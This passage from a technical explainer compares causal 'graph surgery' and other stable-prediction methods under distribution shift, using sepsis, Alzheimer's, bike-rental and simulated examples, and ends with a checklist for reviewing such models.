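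With data from several environments, a modeler can test the condition without knowing the whole graph. Everything downstream of a mutable effect of Y is also downstream of Y, so the modeler only needs to check whether Y is directly linked to any of those variables. The test requires every mutable mechanism to differ between at least two training environments.

### Searching for the safest set of features

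If the condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate each candidate's worst-case risk directly. They prove that the worst case always occurs when each mutable variable is a deterministic function of its causes. This is because, as in the scanner example, each kind of patient has a value of M that makes the expected error largest, and the worst hospital always uses that value. With continuous variables there are infinitely many such functions, so they train a neural network to find one that maximizes the predictor's error.

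Doing this for every subset of features would take too long, but many subsets give identical predictions. Liu and colleagues treat two sets as equivalent if they share a subset that separates Y from all their other members under do(M). Suppose the stable features form a chain, Y → A₁ → A₂ → … → A₂₀. In any subset, the feature nearest to Y makes the others redundant. The 1,048,576 subsets therefore fall into 21 classes, one for each possible nearest feature and one for the empty set.

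The algorithm finds the classes without listing all the subsets. It starts with the variables directly linked to Y, which nothing can separate from Y, and considers each way of including some of them and hiding the rest. For each choice, it finds which remaining variables are still linked to Y and repeats the process. The number of classes grows only polynomially if the graph consists mainly of a few long chains. If every feature is a direct effect of Y, each subset is its own class and the method saves no work over listing them all.

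Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The target in the scan data was a questionnaire score of how well a person copes with everyday activities. The features included the volumes of 22 brain regions, and the environments were seven age groups with 757 people in total. In each of three repetitions, they trained on four age groups and tested on the other three. From a graph learned from the data, they identified three regions as mutable: the caudate, the pallidum and the hippocampus. The graphical condition failed, but the 33.6 million subsets fell into only 25,307 classes. The search took 42 hours, compared with an estimated 6.4 years for all the subsets.

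The table shows the largest mean squared error in any test environment:

| Method | Simulation, condition holds | Simulation, condition fails | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all features | 1.336 | 1.861 | 1.399 |
| Feature selection (Rojas-Carulla and colleagues) | 1.211 | 1.254 | 1.165 |
| Surgery, chosen by source loss | 0.926 | 1.101 | 1.069 |
| Surgery, chosen by worst-case risk | 0.926 | 1.079 | 0.890 |

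Choosing by worst-case risk and choosing by source loss gave the same result in the first simulation, as the theory predicts. In the second, using worst-case risk gave a gain of only 2%, and IB-IRM, a method that learns from several environments without a graph, also reached 1.079. On the Alzheimer's data, the gain was 17%. The subsets with the lowest source loss tended to have higher errors in new age groups, so source loss was a misleading guide to the worst case.

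The Alzheimer's result is encouraging but comes from few people, with only 27 in the youngest group, and the errors varied by about 0.1 between repetitions. The method also assumes that the questionnaire score arises in the same way at every age, which is doubtful for a disease that becomes much more common with age.

### Hidden confounders and the guarantees

Theorem 3 from 2019 is compatible with both later results because it covers only surgery predictors that equal an ordinary conditional distribution, and neither counterexample is of this kind. It also allows hidden confounders. Liu and colleagues assume that there are none, which lets them determine from the graph when such a predictor exists. Theorem 4 allows hidden confounders too, but needs a further assumption, such as the additive effect of frailty. Theorem 5 holds for source loss but not for worst-case risk. All these results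 except Theorem 5 assume that the target's own mechanism stays the same.

The theorem about the least favorable environment assumes a single mutable variable that is not the target. Subbaswamy and colleagues present the alternating training for graphs without hidden confounders. An appendix extends it to graphs with hidden confounders, using the weights that failed in the front-door graph. Even where those weights work, they can make the analysis too pessimistic. In the aspirin example, smoking is not in the data, so the weights describe aspirin use given cancer. Training may then include a hypothetical hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with cancer and to nobody else, where the surgery predictor would score 0.150. But doctors in this example decide whether to give aspirin based on smoking, and no such policy can produce that pattern. The surgery predictor's worst score under a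 policy based on smoking is 0.142.

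## How much accuracy stability costs in experiments

Worst-case theory describes how badly a predictor could do at a hypothetical hospital. Experiments can measure how much less accurate a stable predictor is than an unstable one under familiar conditions, and how far conditions have to shift before the stable one becomes more accurate.

### Three sources of loss

A stable predictor gives up the information in the shifting mechanism, and no method can avoid this loss. It may also discard stable information, as surgery does when the intervention removes an influence that never changes. Finally, it has estimation error because the developer fits it to a limited number of cases. This error can be larger than an ordinary model's if the predictor combines several fitted factors or gives a few patients very large weights.

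The earlier example of test ordering shows all three. Let F be unrecorded frailty, Y the severity of a disease and X the number of tests that staff order:

Y = F + noise

X = F + bY + noise

Frailty and both noise terms have variance one. Only b, the strength of the staff's response to the disease, differs between hospitals, and at the source hospital b = 1. These are the mean squared errors there:

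| Predictor | Error at the source hospital |
|---|---|
| Best regression on X | 0.50 |
| Best prediction from X(Y = 0), the tests ordered if there were no disease | 1.50 |
| Surgery, which reduces to the average of Y | 2.00 |
| Surgery, with the average estimated from 100 patients | 2.02 |

The first step, from 0.50 to 1.50, reflects the predictive value of the staff's response to the disease. The next 0.50 comes from losing stable information about frailty, which do(X) removes along with the response. The last 0.02 is estimation error. The second row is only a benchmark, because nobody can compute X(Y = 0) for a new patient.

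Published experiments report only the total, but their designs often indicate which loss is largest.

### Simulated linear systems

In 2019, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated the aspirin graph with numerical variables:

K = noise

Y = w₁K + noise

A = w₂K + noise

C = w₃Y + w₄A + noise

They drew the four coefficients at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and gave each noise term a standard deviation of 0.1. In the first experiment, only w₂, the prescribing policy, differed between environments. They fitted the surgery predictor to 1,000 cases from one environment. They compared it with an ordinary regression on all the features and with the feature-selection method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, each fitted to 10,000 cases from ten environments. They then tested all three in 100 new environments, with w₂ evenly spaced from −100 to 100, and repeated the whole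 procedure 500 times.

Ordinary regression was the most accurate near the training values of w₂. Farther away, its error grew quickly, while surgery's error stayed level. Smoking is the only cause of aspirin use in this graph, so the intervention removes no stable relationships, and 1,000 cases are plenty for estimating a few coefficients. Surgery was therefore less accurate near the training values almost entirely because it doesn't use the information in the prescribing policy.

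The range of test environments favors surgery. Nearly all the training values of w₂ lie between −3 and 3, but 98 of the 100 test values lie outside that interval. In the similar linear example given earlier, a regression trained at w = 2 beat the stable predictor only between about 0.5 and 4.5. At w = 100 the regression's error would be about 315, compared with 0.667 for the stable predictor. An average over such a range is weak evidence of how the methods would compare across hospitals that differ moderately.

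The only stable feature set here is the empty one, but the feature-selection method kept all the features in 70% of the runs, which made it identical to ordinary regression in those runs. Presumably the ten training environments were often too similar for its statistical test to detect the shift. Using a slower test did not improve the results.

In the second experiment, the target's own mechanism shifted, with test values of w₁ from −10 to 10. No feature set is stable under this shift. The feature-selection method kept all features in 60% of runs and mostly used none in the rest. It did worse than ordinary regression. Surgery was again the only method with a steady error.

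An error that stays the same across environments can still be large. With these equations, surgery under target shift predicts (C − w₄A)/w₃, and its error is 0.01/w₃² in every environment. The error is 0.01 when w₃ = 1, but it rises to 1 when w₃ = 0.1 and the symptom barely responds to the disease. In that case, always guessing the average is more accurate unless |w₁| is about 10 or more. About 8% of random draws make w₃ that small or smaller.

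### Bike rentals

The same paper includes a test on real data with real shifts. The data are 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle rental scheme, and the target R is the square root of the number of rentals. The features are temperature (T), "feels like" temperature (F), humidity (H) and wind speed (W). Subbaswamy and colleagues held out each season in turn within each of two years and trained the models on that year's other three seasons, which gave eight tests.

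Nobody knows the true causal graph. They guessed that the season changes the mechanisms of temperature, humidity and wind, and that unrecorded factors related to time act as hidden confounders. If the guess is right, no feature set is stable, and the surgery predictor is

R̂ = Σ_T E[R | T, H, W, F] P(T | H, W)

Since both models were linear, the formula amounts to replacing the measured temperature with the one that humidity and wind speed would predict.

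They also tested anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size. They set that size to twice the largest standard deviation of any variable in the training data. These are the mean squared errors, averaged over 20 random samples of the data:

| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Feature selection | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
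| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three tests, and anchor regression was best or tied for best in the other five. The average errors over all eight tests were 33.5 for anchor regression, 33.9 for ordinary regression, 34.7 for surgery and 38.3 for feature selection. Surgery also had the largest error in the table, 54.8, even though it is meant to prevent bad failures.

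Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that surgery tends to beat ordinary regression in seasons 3 and 4, where ordinary regression does badly, and they attribute this to stability. Three of the four cases fit this pattern. The exception is season 3 of year 2, where ordinary regression had its worst result and surgery was 7.1 points worse still.

Estimation error may explain part of this. Temperature and "feels like" temperature usually rise and fall together, so a regression can estimate their combined effect well but their separate effects badly. Ordinary regression needs only the combined effect, but surgery replaces one of the two variables and keeps the other, so it depends on the separate effects. Consistent with this, surgery's results varied more between samples, with a standard error of 0.73 in the worst season, compared with 0.17 for ordinary regression.

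The graph may also be wrong. It assumes that people respond to the same weather in the same way all year. If unrecorded factors, such as holidays, vary with the season and affect rentals, the target's own mechanism shifts and this predictor is not stable. The researchers take the poor results of feature selection as some support for their graph. But feature selection could have failed for other reasons, and in four of the eight tests its error was within 0.1 of ordinary regression's.

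### Lactate tests and sepsis

In 2022, Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the surgery predictor for sepsis described earlier on real patient data with simulated shifts. The data cover 278,947 emergency department visits to one hospital over four years. The features are age, gender, vital signs, the result of a lactate test and whether staff ordered that test. The paper gives the prevalence of sepsis as 2.3% in the main text and 2.1% in the appendix, but this hardly affects the comparison because all the models used the same data.

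To imitate hospitals with other ordering policies, the researchers modeled how ordering depends on sepsis, age and gender, gave the coefficient for sepsis 100 different values, and reweighted the test patients to match each one. They compared four logistic regressions:

- The unstable model used all the features in the ordinary way.
- The conditional model left out the lactate result and the order.
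- The interventional model was the surgery predictor.
- The worst-case model came from the alternating training against an imagined opponent.

The unstable model had the best Brier score when the test-ordering policy was close to the source hospital's. All three stable models scored better than it once the log odds ratio between sepsis and test ordering fell below about 1, meaning the odds of getting the test were less than about 2.7 times as high for patients with sepsis as for others.

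The source hospital is far from that point. Its staff ordered the test in 11% of visits, and testing had a correlation of 0.36 with sepsis. These figures imply that they tested between 84% and 88% of patients with sepsis and about 9% of the others, an odds ratio of at least 50. At an odds ratio of 2.7, with the same testing rate for the other patients, they would have tested only about 22% of patients with sepsis. Hospitals differ in how they order lactate tests, but few can leave that many patients with sepsis untested. The unstable model may well be the most accurate of the four under the policies a developer is likely to meet.

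As intended, the worst-case model had almost the same Brier score under every policy, and its highest score was the lowest of the four. But the surgery predictor's highest score was only slightly worse. It also improved noticeably at hospitals that test patients with sepsis more often than others, while the worst-case model did not. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the surgery predictor might be the better choice on average.

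The worst-case model was trained for the Brier score. Under the logarithmic loss, it no longer had the smallest worst-case error and did worse than surgery throughout. This agrees with the theory, in which the least favorable environment depends on the loss function.

In another test, the researchers randomly changed all the coefficients of the ordering model 1,000 times for each group of test patients. The worst-case model's score was again nearly constant. These shifts were milder, because no new coefficient could exceed the original in size by more than 0.1.

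The simulation also doesn't test one important way the stable models could fail. It creates the shifts with the same graph used to build the models, and in that graph ordering a lactate test depends only on sepsis, age and gender. Real doctors order the test because a patient has a fever or a racing heart, usually before anyone has diagnosed sepsis. A real policy change could therefore alter the link between vital signs and ordering, which the experiment never varied. The results for extreme policies also depend on few patients. Only about 700 to 1,000 patients had sepsis and no lactate test, and they carry most of the weight among sepsis cases when the simulated hospital rarely tests such patients.

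### A few labeled cases from the new environment

The studies described so far assume that the developer has no data from the new environment, but a hospital can often supply a few diagnosed cases. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines whether causal knowledge still helps in linear regression when such data are available. The candidate models are ordinary models on different feature sets, so the results concern stable conditioning, not surgery or counterfactual features.

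Their main example has two causes of skin cancer, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

All the noise terms have variance one. In the new population, X₁, X₂ and X₃ each receive an additional shift of size t, while the mechanism of X₄ stays the same. A model trained on the old population then has these errors in the new one:

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and X₄ | All features |
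|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.11 |

The model with all features gives X₃ a weight of one third, so the shift moves its prediction by t/3 and its error is 1/3 + t²/9. It has lower error than the best stable model, whose error is 0.5, as long as t is below about 1.22. Without a shift, requiring stability therefore raises the error by at least 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17. Using only the causes raises the error by another 0.5, to 1, because that model leaves out a symptom that never shifted. It beats the full model only when t exceeds about 2.45.

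Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing among such candidates:

1. Train one model for each candidate feature set on the source data.
2. Train a further model on half of the labeled new cases alone. Discard every candidate that differs from it by more than sampling error would explain, and if none remain, use this model.
3. On the other half, form a weighted average of the remaining candidates and discard those too far from it. Repeat until nothing changes.

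Up to constant factors, the procedure provably never does worse than training on the new cases alone. If the source data are plentiful and one candidate is close to optimal, the procedure can also match that candidate with about log(number of candidates)/Δ labeled cases, where Δ is the gap in error between good and bad candidates. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may take about 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants, the procedure would need hundreds of cases rather than 10,000. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of new cases, which grows slightly faster than the number of features.

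No method can do much better. In some problems, any method that has to choose between two candidates using fewer than about 1/Δ labeled cases will pick the worse one with some fixed probability, even with unlimited source data. Methods that blend the candidates still have an excess error of at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large, because a large shift widens the gap between stable and unstable models. When the gap is small, the new cases aren't enough to identify the better model, but choosing the worse one adds little error.

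Simulations of the skin cancer example tested the procedure with four or eight labeled cases. For small shifts, it stayed close to the model with all features. For medium shifts and four cases, it did worse than the stable model, and the more candidates it had, the worse it did. For large shifts, it chose the stable model even when the candidates were all 16 subsets of the features, which can be listed without any causal knowledge. The causal graph was most useful for medium shifts, which were large enough to harm predictions but too small to detect from four labeled cases.

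A stable model is also less useful when labeled new cases are available. By the usual approximation for linear regression, a model trained only on 30 new cases would have an excess error of about 0.07 in this example, compared with 0.17 for the best stable model. With many more features, training from scratch would take correspondingly more cases.

Kostin and colleagues also ran three experiments on real measurements. Two used a "light tunnel", a laboratory device with lamps, polarizing filters and sensors whose settings researchers can change. In the first, they predicted one sensor's reading from those of other sensors. They used 10,000 records from each of three settings and treated a fourth setting as the new environment. The ordinary source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then a model that used only the features common to every apparently stable set. The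 new procedure had a low error with few labeled cases, and it began to outperform simple selection as the number of cases grew.

In the second experiment, 21 candidate models predicted brightness from camera images. Two methods for finding stable relations gave nearly the same model as ordinary training, probably because the three source settings were too similar. All of these models had high errors. Simple selection among the candidates did worse than training on the new cases alone, but the procedure did not.

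The third experiment used the activity of ten genes in human cells, and its environments were experiments that suppressed different genes. A standard test for stability rejected every feature set, so the procedure selected from all 512 subsets. Because this experiment used no causal knowledge, it can show whether the selection procedure works but not whether causal knowledge helps. In all the real-data tests, the researchers set the procedure's two tolerance constants by a rule of thumb that the theorem does not cover.

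### When the price is worth paying

Most of the evidence for graph surgery in these studies comes from simulated shifts. The linear systems were entirely simulated, and the 2022 sepsis study simulated the changes in ordering. The 2018 sepsis test of counterfactual normalization created its shift by removing patients. Of the four studies here, only the bike rental study tested surgery on a naturally occurring shift, and surgery did slightly worse than ordinary regression on average. But in the Alzheimer's data described earlier, both versions of surgery had a smaller worst-case error across age groups than ordinary regression.

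A larger test on real data concerns a simpler method, which uses only features that cause the target. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models built this way with models that use every feature, on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The models with all features were more accurate in both the old and the new environments in every task. Their accuracy also fell no more than that of the causal models when moving from the old environments to the new ones.

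*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) objects that the relation between several of the "causal" features and the target had shifted, and that nobody had checked this before choosing them. It also points out that the larger models benefited from stable features that are not causes, like X₄ in the skin cancer example. According to *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026), a similar problem arises when the data lack some of the target's causes. Other features can make up for the missing causes, and discarding them lowers accuracy if their relation to the target holds in the new environment. These results suggest that many real shifts are too small, or affect the wrong variables, for a strict stability requirement to be worthwhile. They do not show that surgery fails, since surgery tries to keep stable effects of the target.

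In the skin cancer example, the stable model has the lower average error if the average of t² over the places that will use the model is more than 1.5. If a developer expects no shift at nine hospitals out of ten and a shift of 4 at the tenth, the average is 1.6, so the stable model is very slightly better. If the shift at the tenth hospital is only 3, the average is 0.9 and the ordinary model has the lower error.

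A rare but huge shift can decide which predictor has the lower average error when the target is numerical, because squared error has no upper limit. For a diagnosis, the Brier score can't exceed 1, so an extreme shift affects the average less, and the case for stability depends more on how common shifts are. It also depends on how much harm a failure does. A hospital that uses the sepsis model to decide whom to treat may accept a slightly worse score everywhere to avoid missing patients at a site with unusual testing habits. For bike rentals, the ordinary regression is probably good enough, because a bad forecast only leaves some racks empty.

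## Finding out whether a stable predictor has failed

A developer who chooses a stable predictor gives up some accuracy in exchange for a guarantee of stability. The guarantee holds only if the causal graph is right and every mechanism that can shift has a selection variable. Mistakes in the graph or the selection variables often go unnoticed until the model is used in a new environment.

### Errors in the graph

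In a version of the aspirin example where doctors ignore smoking, the graph is Y → C ← A, with S pointing at aspirin (A). Half of the patients take aspirin, and the other probabilities are as before. P(Y | A, C) is stable in this graph because conditioning on aspirin blocks the only path from S. Among patients with chest pain, the probability of cancer is 0.667 with aspirin and 0.500 without it.

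Now suppose that the modeler has overlooked acid reflux, which nobody records. Half of the patients have it, and it raises the chance of chest pain by 0.25 in every group. Aspirin irritates the stomach, so doctors at the source hospital give it to 0.2 of patients with reflux and 0.8 of the others. At a second hospital these two figures are swapped. The chance of chest pain is then:

| | No reflux | Reflux | Average, source hospital | Average, second hospital |
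|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, aspirin | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Cancer, no aspirin | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| No cancer, aspirin | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No cancer, no aspirin | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The source averages are exactly the figures that the original example used, so the source records look the same with or without reflux. At the second hospital, the true probability of cancer for a patient with aspirin and chest pain is

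(0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.500

and for a patient with chest pain and no aspirin it is 0.625. The model still gives 0.667 and 0.500, so it ranks the two patients in the wrong order.

Reflux adds the edge A ↔ C, which creates the path S → A ↔ C ← Y. Aspirin and chest pain are both colliders on this path, and the model conditions on both, which opens it. Surgery cannot fix this because aspirin now shares a c-component with its effect, chest pain. With the correct graph, the ID algorithm would have found no stable predictor except the base rate.

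Reversing an edge can cause a similar failure. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) discusses models that use a covariate, such as age or body mass index, whose distribution varies between environments. If the covariate causes the disease, the model should include it, because conditioning on it blocks the path from S. But suppose the modeler draws an arrow from body weight to the disease when the disease actually causes weight loss. Weight is then a collider between S and the disease, so including it makes the model unstable.

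A reversed edge can also make a check on the finished model unreliable. Every invariant model satisfies the independence pattern that Tan and colleagues aimed for if the label causes the text, but an invariant model may not satisfy it if the text causes the label, so a sound model could fail the check.

Subbaswamy and colleagues (2022) suggest using data to narrow down the graph. Independence tests can identify a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. The modeler can build a predictor for each graph and compare them, but needs data from a new environment to find out which predictors are really stable. Alternatively, the modeler can look for a predictor that is stable in every graph in the set, as *I-SPEC* does. In the reflux example, the graphs with and without the confounder imply the same independences, so the cautious choice is again the base rate.

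### Shifts outside the diagram

A predictor derived from a correct graph still fails if a mechanism without a selection variable changes. For example, the surgery predictor in the original aspirin example gives wrong probabilities at a hospital with a different share of smokers. Adding selection variables prevents such failures, but each one reduces the information the predictor can use.

Sometimes the new environment has a different graph. A selection variable on aspirin allows doctors to respond differently to the causes of aspirin already in the graph, but not to start responding to something else. Suppose doctors at the source hospital ignore reflux, so the graph without the confounder is correct there. The model then gives a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain a cancer probability of 0.563. If the next hospital gives aspirin to 20% of patients with reflux and 80% of the others,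 the true probability there is 0.667, even though only prescribing has changed. A graph meant for many hospitals should therefore contain every arrow that exists at any of them. An unnecessary arrow does not make a predictor unstable, though it may rule out a useful predictor.

Held-out data from the source hospital reveal none of these problems, because an unstable relation holds for the held-out patients as well as the training patients. In the first reflux example, the model's Brier score on held-out source patients is 0.137 whether or not the confounder exists, and it rises to 0.147 only at the second hospital. A larger held-out set would only make the estimate of 0.137 more precise. Held-out data can, however, expose a badly fitted factor or a noisy counterfactual feature.

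### Imitating a shift with source data

Source data can still show how a model would respond to a particular shift. The evaluator weights the evaluation set using the same method that imitates hypothetical hospitals when training against the worst environment.

Suppose a hospital tests 80% of patients with a disease, and a reviewer wants to imitate a hospital that tests 50%. Tested patients with the disease get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and untested ones get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average of the model's losses estimates its loss at the imitated hospital. The reviewer needs only the loss for each patient, not the model.

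In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) describe changes in testing policy by adding an amount δ to the log odds of testing, with separate values for sick and healthy patients. They warn that the weights must reflect how doctors actually decide whom to test. If doctors order tests based on age and disease but the weights use only disease, the weighted patients have a different age distribution from the original ones, which no change in testing policy could cause.

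### Estimating the worst case

A reviewer who doesn't know which policy to imitate can search for the most harmful one. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) divide the variables into the mutable ones M, a set Z whose distribution stays fixed, and the rest. They then look for the share q of patients with the highest expected loss, selecting patients only by M and Z and taking the same share at every value of Z. The search covers any new policy that makes no value of M more than 1/q times as likely as before.

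For example, suppose all patients have the same Z and 20% go untested. The model's expected loss is 0.6 for untested patients and 0.1 for tested ones, so the average is 0.20. With q = 0.4, the worst subsample contains all the untested patients and an equal number of tested ones, and its average loss is 0.35.

In general, let μ(M, Z) be the expected loss given M and Z, and let η(Z) be the cutoff that separates the worst share q at each value of Z. The worst-case loss is

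R = E[η(Z) + max(μ(M, Z) − η(Z), 0) / q]

The obvious estimate fits models of μ and η and plugs them into this formula. But flexible models such as random forests smooth their estimates and learn slowly, and the plug-in estimate inherits their errors. The 2021 method removes most of this bias by adding a correction for each selected patient, (actual loss − estimated μ) / q. The estimate of μ then cancels out of the sum, and a selected patient contributes

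η + (actual loss − η) / q

The model of μ now serves only to select patients. Mistakes about patients near the cutoff matter little, because their expected loss is close to η. Errors in η also nearly cancel, because the selected patients make up a share q at every value of Z. As in cross-fitting, the method estimates μ and η for each patient from other patients' data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, even if the fitted models converge more slowly, and they derive confidence intervals. For small q, the intervals become wide, and smoothing may hide rare high-loss cases, so the estimate can be too optimistic.

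They tested the method on the sepsis data described earlier, holding out 10,000 visits for evaluation. M was whether staff ordered a lab test, and Z was demographics and sepsis status. They fitted two random forests, an ordinary model and a surgery predictor, and used inverse probability weights for the surgery predictor.

To check the estimates, they used 96,574 visits to a second hospital in the same network, where staff ordered the test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first. The worst subsample with an ordering rate of 23% had q = 0.39. The ordinary model's estimated accuracy in that subsample was about the same as its real accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the second hospital's policy may not have been the worst with that ordering rate. Sepsis was also more common there (2.8% of visits against 2.1%), which may explain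 some of the loss of accuracy.

The surgery predictor did better in its worst subsamples than the ordinary model did in its own, but the difference was statistically significant only for q of 0.1 or less. A q of 0.1 allows policies that make a decision up to ten times as likely for some patients. The ordinary model did worst where staff tested patients widely instead of selectively, yet doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly. It also beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score for detecting deterioration, in all of the ordinary model's worst subsamples. A reviewer could reasonably approve the ordinary model for most hospitals on this evidence.

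Thams and colleagues point out that q is difficult to choose. In their example of lab testing, the worst 20% corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. They prefer to limit δ, which is easier to relate to a real policy. Their method approximates the loss by a quadratic function of δ, because weighted estimates vary too much when the weights are large. The approximation is accurate only for small shifts.

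All of these tests can change how often things happen in the data, but they cannot show what happens in situations the data don't include. They also assume the graph is correct. If a reviewer reweights the source data in the reflux example to simulate another aspirin policy, 60% of cancer patients on aspirin still have chest pain, and the model appears stable. The reweighted data match a real policy change only if Z accounts for any confounding between the mutable variable and its effects.

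### Testing with a small sample from the new environment

A few hundred cases from the new environment can reveal much more. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, wanted to know why a skin diagnosis model that was about equally accurate for all age groups in the United States had a gap of 13 percentage points between age groups in Colombia. Their method draws a simple causal graph and tests each variable in turn:

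1. Train a classifier to tell the two environments apart from the variable's parents.
2. Use its output to weight the cases, so that the parents have the same distribution in both environments.
3. Compare the weighted average of the variable between environments. Repeat this on random resamples of the data and combine the results in one significance test.

A difference that remains after weighting suggests an arrow from S to the variable being tested. For an image, the test compares a summary, such as the output of a diagnostic model. When Schrouff and colleagues compared the source data with itself, the test gave false alarms in 2% to 8.5% of cases, against an intended 5%. When they removed some patients so that the remaining patients with acne were older on average, the test correctly detected changes in age and diagnosis and no change in the images.

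They then applied it to real differences between environments. The source for both skin comparisons was a US teledermatology service, and the source for the third was a set of general intensive care units:

| New environment | Shift detected | No shift detected |
|---|---|---|
| Teledermatology in Colombia | Age, diagnosis, images | Sex |
| Skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand | Age, sex, diagnosis, images | None |
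| Cardiac intensive care units | Age, sex, previous illnesses, treatments | Lab results and vital signs, length of stay |

These results pose a problem for graph surgery because, in both skin comparisons, the mechanisms of the diagnosis and of the images had both changed. If a modeler marked both as mutable, graph surgery would leave nothing to predict with.

The two negative results for intensive care are weak evidence of stability. A classifier could identify a patient's unit from their demographics, illnesses and treatments with 87% accuracy, so few patients were comparable across units and the test may have missed a real shift. The model's overall accuracy in predicting long stays did not reveal the shifts either, since it was 78.6% in the general units and 79.7% in the cardiac ones.

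The test compares a single average, so opposite changes can cancel. In the reflux example, chest pain is more common at the second hospital than at the source among aspirin users, but less common among other patients. With equal weight on each combination of cancer and aspirin, the average is 0.475 at both hospitals, so the test would miss both changes. Running the test separately for aspirin users and other patients would reveal them. With plentiful source data, about a hundred diagnosed patients from the second hospital would usually be enough.

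A positive result can occur even if no mechanism has changed. Reflux, cancer and aspirin cause pain in the same way at both hospitals, and the problem is the missing confounder. Still, the separate tests would show that the predictor is unsafe. The test also cannot measure the quality of the labels. The US diagnoses came from clinicians' opinions, while biopsies confirmed some of the Australian ones.

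### Learning invariance from several environments

Few people can draw a correct graph of dozens of variables, let alone of the pixels in an image, so a developer with data from several hospitals might prefer an algorithm that finds whatever predicts the target in the same way at every one. Pooling the data does not do this. When Schrouff and colleagues trained on the US and Australian data together, the accuracy gap between age groups in Colombia was still 11 points.

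Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for invariance explicitly. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) defines it as a search for a representation of the features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. IRM needs no graph and can work with images and text.

Subbaswamy and colleagues reply that a user of a model trained with IRM can't tell which shifts it is stable under, because IRM does not identify how the training environments differ. Nobody can therefore tell which new hospitals the model is safe to use in, and a developer can't require protection against a particular shift. In the graph-based approach, the list of shifts is explicit.

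Theoretical results support this reply. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), the linear version of the method is guaranteed to find the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than dimensions of unstable features. Otherwise, a classifier that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one. The nonlinear version fails unless the training environments roughly cover all the possible ones. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that when several invariant predictors exist, the one that does best in the training environments may do badly in a new environment.

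A newer method doesn't need several environments. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) assume that the target equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. The squared error of that function is then the same on average whether its prediction is high or low, which can be tested on a single dataset. They create artificial environments by giving more weight to cases with certain predictions, and penalize models whose error changes between environments. But other functions can pass the same test, and Yang and colleagues note that data from one distribution cannot confirm the causal assumption. Their artificial shifts also leave P(Y | X) unchanged, where X is all the features, while a new prescribing policy in the aspirin example changes it.

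The reply to IRM relies on an explicit list of shifts, which is of little use if the graph is wrong. The approaches can be combined. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest using data from several environments to detect which mechanisms differ, then reweighting the evaluation data to imitate each shift and checking whether the learned model's probabilities remain accurate.

### A checklist for reviewers

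1. Ask for the graph, and for a reason behind every missing arrow and every missing selection variable. Look especially for unrecorded causes that a mutable variable shares with its effects.
2. Add the most plausible missing confounder and run the ID algorithm again. If the predictor is no longer identifiable, its stability depends on that confounder being absent.
3. Reweight the evaluation data to imitate each declared shift, and then shifts in the mechanisms that the developer assumes are stable. This shows which undeclared shift would do the most harm.
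4. Estimate the worst-case loss for several values of q, and describe the policy behind each result. Ignore policies that no hospital would adopt, and compare the predictor with an ordinary model and with current practice.
5. Before using the model at a new site, collect at least a hundred diagnosed cases and test every mechanism that the predictor relies on, separately for patients with and without each treatment or test that may shift. Do not treat a negative result from a small or poorly matched sample as proof of stability.
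6. Ask the staff there how they decide on tests and treatments, and how they confirm the diagnosis.
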